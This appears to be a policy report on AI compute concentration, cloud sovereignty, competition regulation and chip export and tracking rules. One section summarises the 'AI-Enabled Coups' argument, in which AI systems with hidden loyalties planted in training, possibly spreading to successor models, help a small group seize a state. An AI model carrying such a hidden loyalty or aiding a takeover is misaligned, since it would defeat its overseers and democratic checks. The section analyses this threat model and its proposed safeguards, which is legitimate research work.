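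By then the recordings had probably gone. The Guardian reported, in extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The Guardian put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes, which would take about a week to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Microsoft's decision forced the unit to store its data elsewhere and ended its access to some AI tools, but there is no sign that this stopped the surveillance.

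### Who should decide?

An operator can act faster than a court or parliament, and its contract gives it the right to withdraw. Without that right, a company could not refuse to take part in abuse even after finding good evidence of it. But Microsoft was poorly placed to find such evidence because it had promised not to read its customers' data, and it learned about the recordings from journalists. It also faced pressure from employee protests and had a profitable contract to protect, and neither is a good basis for judging whether surveillance is justified.

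Elected governments have a better claim to make such decisions, but it is unclear which government should. The customer was Israeli, the provider was American and the data centre was in the Netherlands. Israel had ordered the surveillance, so it could hardly judge it neutrally. The Palestinians whose calls were recorded had no say in the policy of any of the three governments.

The best arrangement would probably let a provider suspend a service under published rules, then have a court or regulator where the data is stored examine evidence from both sides and confirm or reverse the suspension. A Dutch ruling could bind every provider in the Netherlands, so a customer could not escape it by moving from Microsoft to Amazon there. The customer could still move the data abroad or build its own data centre, as the NSA did in Utah. Regulators would have to protect real military secrets, and providers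 might lose government customers to rivals in countries without such rules.

### Europe's two worries about American clouds

European governments worry both that the United States could read their data and that it could cut off their services. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because section 702 gave Europeans too little protection. In September 2025 a lower EU court rejected a challenge to a new agreement, and the challenger appealed. The new agreement relies partly on the American oversight board, which is now short of members.

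In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data, stored with it by public bodies, to the American government without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He was right not to promise, because a company can resist an unlawful order but has to obey a valid one.

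The second worry grew in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Encryption does not prevent this kind of interruption.

### Do sovereign clouds solve the problem?

A "sovereign cloud" is a cloud service designed to limit foreign control, though companies use the label for very different arrangements. In January 2026 Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, with local subsidiaries, staff in the EU and systems that can keep running if they lose contact with the rest of Amazon. These measures would help if a cable broke or if Amazon's American staff tried to look at the data. But Amazon still owns the subsidiaries, and an American court could decide that the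 parent company controls their data. Amazon's main defence is its claim that its servers give its own staff no way to read what customers run on them.

In another design, a European company runs American software. S3NS, which the French defence firm Thales controls, offers Google's cloud technology from data centres in France. In December 2025 it met SecNumCloud, a French security standard that limits any one non-European shareholder to 24% of a provider and all of them together to 39%. An American order to Google should produce no customer data, because Google has no access to it. S3NS still needs Google's updates, so it has to check them for hidden changes. A ban on exporting the software would leave S3NS with a system that slowly went out of date.

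Some governments are replacing the American software as well. In January 2026 France said that its ministries would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom by 2027 with Visio, a state-developed video service hosted by a French cloud company. This removes most of those calls' exposure to American law, although the servers still contain American-designed processors. Replacing a video service is much easier than replacing a hyperscaler's databases and AI tools.

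Courts outside Europe can order a European company that operates in their country to hand over data it stores elsewhere. OVHcloud, a French provider, has a Canadian subsidiary, and in September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for customer data that OVHcloud stored outside Canada, including in France. French law forbids the company from handing over such data except through official channels between governments.

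No sovereign cloud keeps data from the government of the country that hosts it. The EU has also given investigators powers much like those in the CLOUD Act. Since 18 August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let a prosecutor or judge in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever it is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover any company that offers services in the EU, including American ones.

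## How much power does ownership give a few firms?

Five American firms (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Cloud customers rarely leave the largest of these firms, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing from them and a few others. It is much less certain that this ownership could help anyone take over a government, because that would depend more on who controls the AI than on who owns the chips.

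### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates ownership by adding up the AI chips that the main makers have sold since 2022 and dividing them among buyers, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%. By its estimates, the five American firms' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. This share is higher than their share of Nvidia's sales because it includes the chips they design themselves.

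Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives larger firms more weight. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms has an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. The 2023 American merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

This table applies the index to the chip stock. The totals for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle come from Epoch AI, as rounded in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

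| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total | 15.65 | 78% | 1,265 |

The other 22% belongs to Chinese companies, smaller neoclouds and others. If these owners are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the index. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so the rest is at most as concentrated as about five firms of CoreWeave's size, which would add 90. The index is therefore between 1,265 and about 1,355, equivalent to a market of seven or eight equal firms.

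These figures are already old, because world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents in place in late 2025 would make up about 30% of the stock at the end of 2026.

The Chinese share is also uncertain because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. Even 13% would be only about half of Google's share.

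### Crediting the tenants instead

Cloud partners own virtually all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The next table credits computing to the developer that uses it, based on estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, because newly sold chips take a few months to install.

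| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The squares of these shares add up to a concentration index of only about 325. Google and Meta also run their advertising and recommendation systems on AI chips, and counting all their in-house work would raise the index to roughly 470. Counting Microsoft's and Amazon's own use would raise it further, but nobody knows how much they use. Even so, use is probably much less concentrated than ownership.

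The figure for Anthropic's computing capacity rests on weak evidence, because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors how much capacity Anthropic had. Anthropic's reported spending on computing in 2025 suggests a smaller capacity, though it may have spent less because its chips are cheaper.

The gap between ownership and use may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world capacity and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. If they split that 80% equally, they alone would bring the index for tenants to 3,200. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects their share to grow faster. According to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*,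 he forecasts that the two firms will control most of the world's usable AI computing by 2028, because they will take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and new chips do three to five times as much computing per watt.

Neither index measures power directly. The owners' index counts Meta as a supplier, although Meta has no cloud business and rents chips from others. It also doesn't account for whether any capacity is free. If Google, which owns a quarter of the chips, refused to serve a developer, the developer would find little capacity elsewhere in a year when other customers had already reserved most of the rest.

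### Prices and switching in the cloud

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has looked most closely at ordinary cloud customers. Its *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended on 31 July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing and storage in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google 5–10%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for that market is at least 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, and about 2,500 using the midpoint of each range. The market for renting ordinary servers is therefore considerably more concentrated than the ownership of AI chips.

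Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. One reason is the "egress fee", a charge for taking data out. At five cents per gigabyte, for example, moving a petabyte would cost $50,000, on top of the cost of rewriting software for the new provider.

A low switching rate could also mean that customers are happy. The CMA had better evidence of market power in both firms' returns, which had been well above their cost of capital for years. It calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year, out of spending of £10.5 billion. The CMA gave this figure as an illustration, not an estimate of the actual overcharge, and found that some prices had risen while others had fallen.

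Microsoft has a further advantage because it owns software that many companies can't do without, such as Windows Server. The CMA found that, for some products, Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more at wholesale than it charged some of its own cloud customers at retail. A rival must then either lose money on the software or pass the cost on and look expensive compared with Microsoft.

The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board investigate whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that the board instead accepted voluntary steps from both firms on 31 March 2026. They agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, to cut the fees for customers who use two clouds at once, and to connect their data centres directly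 to each other's and to Google's. The board opened a formal investigation only into Microsoft's business software, where it had seen no real progress on licensing.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both firms had dropped the switching fees and built the first direct links, with Google. The Competition and Markets Authority still wants them to make it easier to manage logins and move systems between clouds. It will check again in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full investigation.

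The CMA also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling. Microsoft disagrees and says its products work with competitors' tools. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, counted 25 organisations in favour. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, says Microsoft's licensing costs the public sector £60 million a year, but Google, one of the coalition's backers, would gain from a ruling against Microsoft.

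The voluntary route removed the switching fees within a year of the inquiry, probably faster than a formal investigation would have. But fees matter only to customers who have already decided to leave, and the technical obstacles are harder to remove, though firms can more easily promise to do so. The Computer Weekly opinion article *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* argues for commitments that the regulator can enforce. If the 1% figure hasn't moved by the spring, the CMA will have little reason to keep waiting.

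On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts duties on "gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers. Two were to decide whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they fall short of the law's usual thresholds. Those thresholds rely on numbers of users, which suits social networks better than clouds. The Commission aimed to finish these two investigations in about a year. The third, due to take about 18 months, was to examine whether rules written for app stores and search engines can deal with problems in cloud computing.

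### Who gets computing, and on what terms

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that AI had not yet changed cloud competition much, because only a few customers, mainly AI developers, rented accelerators. But the firms that own the chips are often those developers' suppliers, investors and competitors at once.

In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, using contracts they had obtained through legal orders. The cloud firms had invested over $20 billion and received shares of the developers' equity and revenue, some rights to be consulted or to exclude rivals, and confidential technical information. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff worried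 that such terms could make it costly for developers to leave and hard for other start-ups to get computing, but they did not find that anyone had broken the law.

The report led to no new rules for such partnerships. The FTC was separately investigating Microsoft on antitrust grounds, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the agency was demanding information from Microsoft's competitors about cloud computing and AI.

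Bargaining has changed the terms of cloud deals more than regulators have. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and until October 2025 it could still match any rival's offer of new capacity. OpenAI had already added Oracle, CoreWeave and Google by then, and has since signed with Amazon. In April 2026 OpenAI gave up its 20% share of Microsoft's revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of the gross margin on sales that they host. That came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue, which is a substantial commission but hardly a sign that they control the company.

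Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that an owner of data centres may rent computing capacity to a competitor on a large scale. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, over twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its computing in 2025. By late October, Anthropic was SpaceX's biggest customer, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). SpaceX would have given up that income if it had refused to serve rivals.

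Several suppliers want to sell computing power to the large developers, but the price is high, and smaller customers pay it too. Epoch AI reports that the rental price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A university group or a new company can't offer $15 billion, and it has no equity stake to trade for priority. The FTC's staff described the danger that partnerships leave too little computing power for everyone else. In 2026 that looks more serious than the danger that Amazon or Google will deny computing power to Anthropic.

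### Could control of AI help a small group seize power?

Governments depend on these same firms, as the intelligence contracts show. That gives the firms ordinary political influence, since a minister may hesitate to fine a company that runs the tax system. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the far more dramatic argument that advanced AI could let a very small group, perhaps one person, take over a state, including an established democracy.

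In the past, anyone who seized power usually needed many people to help, including soldiers, officials and police, and some coups have failed because those people refused. However, a coup may need only a few military units if everyone else stays passive.

Next, they suppose that AI will do much of this work, including planning, cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons design and the control of robotic forces, better than people can. A leader could then do without the people who might have refused. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise behind many such scenarios, arguing that organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology, however quickly it improves in the laboratory, especially where mistakes are dangerous. As long as an army has human crews, mechanics and supply officers, they can refuse orders. However, armies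 at war adopt useful weapons quickly, and the plotters would need to automate only the units essential to their plan.

The third premise is that AI systems could be loyal to one person. A president might openly order military AI that obeys only the president, or an engineer might hide a loyalty in a model during training. Davidson and his co-authors fear that a hidden loyalty could spread if AI models help build their successors. Nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty would survive years of retraining, testing and use by millions of people in a real system. But testers can't yet prove that a model has no hidden loyalty, so this premise is hard to dismiss.

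Finally, a few people would need access to much better AI than anyone else. This could happen if one developer used AI to speed up its own research and got far ahead of the others, or if a government merged the leading projects. The figures on computing are evidence against the argument for now, since no developer used more than about 11–14% of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025, and five had enough to compete. Patel's forecast would greatly weaken this objection if it came true.

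Owning chips is also different from controlling AI. OpenAI decides how its models behave but owns almost none of the hardware, so a plotter inside OpenAI would need Microsoft, Oracle and others to keep the machines running. This is only a weak check, because a hosting company that doesn't look at its customers' work won't notice a plot. The check is missing at Google and SpaceX, where the same company owns the chips and trains the model. Any private plotter would also have to keep control of large data centres that the army can reach by road. A head of state, who already commands the army, is therefore a more plausible culprit than a chief executive. Davidson and his co-authors take both possibilities equally seriously.

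They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share their most powerful systems with several parts of government so that no office has sole access. These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, and they make sense even to someone who thinks the scenario unlikely. The argument also counts against some plans for AI safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have to take charge of the most advanced AI. Such a project might be better at keeping out foreign spies, but it would remove the rivalry that makes it harder to seize power.

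### Countries with no AI computing

Most countries have no say over any of this hardware. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), found that the large cloud providers offer AI accelerators in just over 30 countries. They distinguish between control of the land a data centre stands on, the company that runs it and the supply of chips inside. A country can have the first without the others. In earlier work, they separated a "Compute North", which hosts chips good enough to train advanced models, from a "Compute South", whose chips suit only running them, and from "compute deserts", which have neither kind of chip.

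A company in Nairobi can still rent AI chips in Frankfurt, but it has no protection if the price doubles or a foreign government orders the provider to cut it off. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on the number of AI chips that most countries could import, then withdrew them in May before companies had to comply.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only part of the world's capacity, and found about 75% of that part in the United States and 15% in China. Some Americans want to extend this lead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), for example, argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. A democratic lead might be better for most people than a Chinese one, but it offers little to a country outside the coalition, which would still depend on decisions made elsewhere.

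### Rivals, entrants, cheaper chips and open models

Ownership has become more concentrated even though the large owners compete fiercely with one another. The five firms' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, during the industry's fastest expansion yet. Their competition is still the best reason not to worry. Without it, their enormous spending is hard to explain, since a cartel would hold back supply to keep prices up.

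New firms have entered the market. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and about 520,000 two years later, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, built one of the largest AI sites in the world within a few years of its founding. But both needed billions of dollars and a few huge customers. Microsoft also rents some of the neoclouds' chips and rents them out again, so a new owner doesn't always give customers another supplier to choose from.

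Cheaper computing helps people who want a fixed amount of it. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing, which grew 2.6 times. A hospital that needs a model to summarise letters will therefore pay less each year, but a start-up trying to train the best model in the world gains nothing relative to Google, because Google's chips improve too.

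Open models, which anyone can download and run, do more to spread power. A business that dislikes OpenAI's terms can run a DeepSeek model on chips it owns or rents from one of dozens of providers. This limits what the leading developers can charge, as long as open models stay only slightly behind. Open models do little to reduce the power of companies that rent out the hardware, since they collect rent whichever model the customer picks.

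### What could governments do?

Interoperability rules are the most developed remedy. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and from 12 January 2027 it bans all charges for doing so. Providers can still pass on their costs to a customer who uses two clouds at once. The rules should help new projects most, since engineers can design them from the start to move between providers. A banking system with 20 years of code tied to one provider's database will probably stay where it is. These rules also don't help a developer who can't find available chips at any provider.

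A government could go further and separate businesses whose interests conflict, for instance by making Google sell its cloud division. Google says about half of its computing for AI goes to the cloud business. If a split divided its chips equally, two owners with 12.5% each would replace one with 25%, and the ownership index would fall by about 310 points, to around 1,000. Rival developers could then rent Google's chips without paying a competitor. But the split might break up the teams that design chips and models together, and that joint work is how Google came to offer an alternative to Nvidia.

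A milder version would leave the company whole but require it to treat outside customers the same as its own laboratory. Britain did this with BT. Its network division, Openreach, became a legally separate company within the group and must serve BT's competitors on equal terms. Equal treatment is harder to check for AI chips than for phone lines, because a priority customer may get the newest chips a few months early, which is enough to matter. Still, requiring equal treatment would be a sensible first step, along with a ban on using a tenant's confidential information to help the owner's AI team.

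Public computing addresses the shortage directly. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed AI "gigafactories", which companies would build with public support. Each would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were like those at Abilene. Gigafactories on this scale won't give Europe a rival to Google. It would take six to match Colossus 2, and Anthropic alone was using nearly five times one site's computing power at the end of 2025.

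Publicly funded gigafactories could do a lot for people whom the market serves badly. One site could give 1,000 research groups 100 chips each, which is more than most universities can afford. The benefit depends on who gets to use the chips. If the companies that run a gigafactory rent most of it to the highest bidder, the public will have paid for another neocloud. Ministers who choose the users could use access to reward friends. Astronomers have long shared scarce telescopes by having panels of scientists rank proposals. The same method would suit a public data centre, with a fixed share of capacity set aside for small companies.

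## Can governments oversee AI through the data centres it runs on?

Governments can use data centres to identify who has enough computing power to build the most advanced AI, and they can keep some of that power from others by controlling chips. Neither method reveals much about how the chips are used. As of late 2026, compute governance (the use of rules about chips and data centres to oversee AI) consists mostly of export controls. The United States restricts which foreign companies may buy or rent advanced chips, but no federal law requires companies to report how many AI chips they run domestically.

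### Why regulate hardware?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the classic case for governing AI through computing power. AI also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those almost instantly, while hardware is harder to move and hide. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can detect hardware, measure it and deny people access to it, and that few companies can make it.

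Large AI sites are detectable because thousands of chips in one place need a lot of power and cooling. Using public evidence, Epoch AI has found sites that it estimates hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, and a government could also demand documents. Chips are harder to find than buildings. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of Nvidia chips smuggled into China is over five times its lowest.

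Hardware is excludable, meaning its owner can stop other people from using it. But a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia, so controls on shipments alone leave a gap. Still, the owner of a rented chip can cut off a customer at once, while a government can rarely get back a chip that has been sold.

Anyone who can count a data centre's chips can easily calculate its computing power, because data sheets list the chips' speeds. Outsiders have to estimate it, with much larger errors.

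The supply chain has changed most since 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%. Google and Amazon now use large numbers of their own accelerators. Most advanced chips still come from one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. China is building a separate supply chain, and American export rules can't keep Huawei's chips from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

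### A threshold of 100,000 chips

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register printed as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), told companies to report large computing clusters to the government, including their location and total capacity. According to DatacenterDynamics, it covered machines in a single data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold was:

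10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

The order did not specify the length of the numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough.

According to Epoch AI, the leading sites had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. Colossus 2 now has 1.475 million, nearly 15 times the threshold. The first of Abilene's eight buildings would exceed the threshold on its own, but Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000, would fall below it.

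Developers also had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If chips average 40% of their peak speed during training, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to do that much computation. Colossus 2 could do it in two days. Cluster reports would therefore have shown who could train such a model, but not whether the chips were training one, answering customers' questions or sitting idle.

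President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rules. Three days later he issued a new order on removing barriers to AI development, which did not restore the reporting requirement. Congress had not restored it by law as of September 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

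The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not fill this gap either. Six AI companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments concern how companies manage their AI, and published accounts mention no duty to report chips or data centres. The accord is also not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions data centres mainly to report that Trump wants them built faster.

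An environmental bill might reveal more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a proposal to require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint every year. At Abilene's efficiency, 50 MW of IT power supports about 62,000 H100-equivalents. The reports would therefore cover sites well below the 2023 threshold, but a company could comply without disclosing whose AI runs there.

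### Who is renting the chips?

The strictest check on cloud customers took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

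Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 has about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is less than a hundredth of the 2023 threshold. At Abilene, about 300 chips would reach it and use 0.6 MW.

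TPP also avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones but count half as much. If a chip's score still varies with the length of the numbers it processes, the highest score counts, according to the rules reproduced in Gomsa (2026).

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. It also applies if a data centre's use changes after its chips arrive, such as when one in Singapore takes on a large Chinese customer. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

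These checks would reveal large Chinese customers that use their own names, but they could miss shell companies and customers who stay under the limit at each of many unrelated providers. A customer with twenty accounts of 700 H100s each would have 14,000 in total. Slow connections between the groups of chips would make them poorly suited to training one large model, but each group could run copies of a trained one. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. To apply that exemption, a provider has to know what its customer uses the chips for, and many providers promise not to monitor this. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule, because no chip leaves the United States.

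Sales to China itself have other conditions. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen remote users.

Nvidia also sets its own conditions for customers. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that neoclouds must hand over customer lists before Nvidia allocates them chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud providers must also earn 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia can enforce such terms faster than a government because it can stop supplying a customer. But it has not published the customer-list requirement, so outsiders can't judge whether it treats customers fairly.

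### Where is the chip?

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, so if a chip answers a coded request within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 km from the sender. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could make it seem closer only with a copy of the secret key that identifies it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses signal delays and data from the servers to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The software covers over 100,000 GPUs. Even if each has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, together they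 amount to little more than 1% of the AI computing capacity in place at the end of 2025.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for its location checks, and cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Johor from Singapore, just across the strait. The checks also don't show who is using the chips remotely. A chip that stops reporting should prompt questions, although it may be broken.

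The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory for exported advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to impose its own tool on customers makes his account more believable.

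Congress may soon decide on the tracking bill and two other chip bills. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, supported the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill, which has not yet become law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

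### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can check what a company reports. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register that would record who owns each AI chip. If a site has registered 500,000 chips but secretly sold 1% of them, an inspector who picks 300 chips at random from the register has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. The sample would barely need to grow for a site ten times as large. The inspector would also have to test that the chips are real, for instance by having each one sign a message with a built-in key.

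Counting chips doesn't show what they are used to compute, and a register omits any that nobody declared. Sastry and colleagues suggest monitoring that reveals a few facts about a computing job, such as its size, without exposing the data or the model. They warn that some of their proposals still need basic research.

### Europe and China regulate something else

The EU's AI Act applies to developers and their models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict models and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month.

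| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Revoked | 10^20 operations per second at one site | 100,000 H100s |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 operations to train a model | 100,000 H100s for about 3 days |
| US remote-access rule | In force | 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | 750 H100s |

A developer can't avoid the EU threshold by training at several sites, because the law counts all the operations together. But the Commission depends largely on the developer's own figures, which data-centre records could help check. For example, if a developer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of peak speed, the chips perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer that reported only 10^24 would need to explain the difference.

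China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. American policy, by contrast, has moved towards treating remote use much like a shipment. The Chinese draft would control what leaves the country but would not create any outside check on data centres in China.

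### Thresholds age, and work moves

Better algorithms need less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models over time. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 with 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. Cheaper chips would also bring more ordinary projects above the threshold. Regulators can revise thresholds, and new abilities will probably still appear first at the largest sites. A threshold therefore gives governments a few years' warning of what smaller developers will be able to do, but it can't stop those abilities from becoming common.

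Developers can also spread their work across several sites. A company with 20 sites of 90,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report under the 2023 definition, despite having 1.8 million chips in total. Microsoft has already linked its Fairwater sites for training, and in 2025 Epoch AI expected that the largest training run in 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any site has now. Any new reporting rule should count linked sites together, as the 2026 export rule does.

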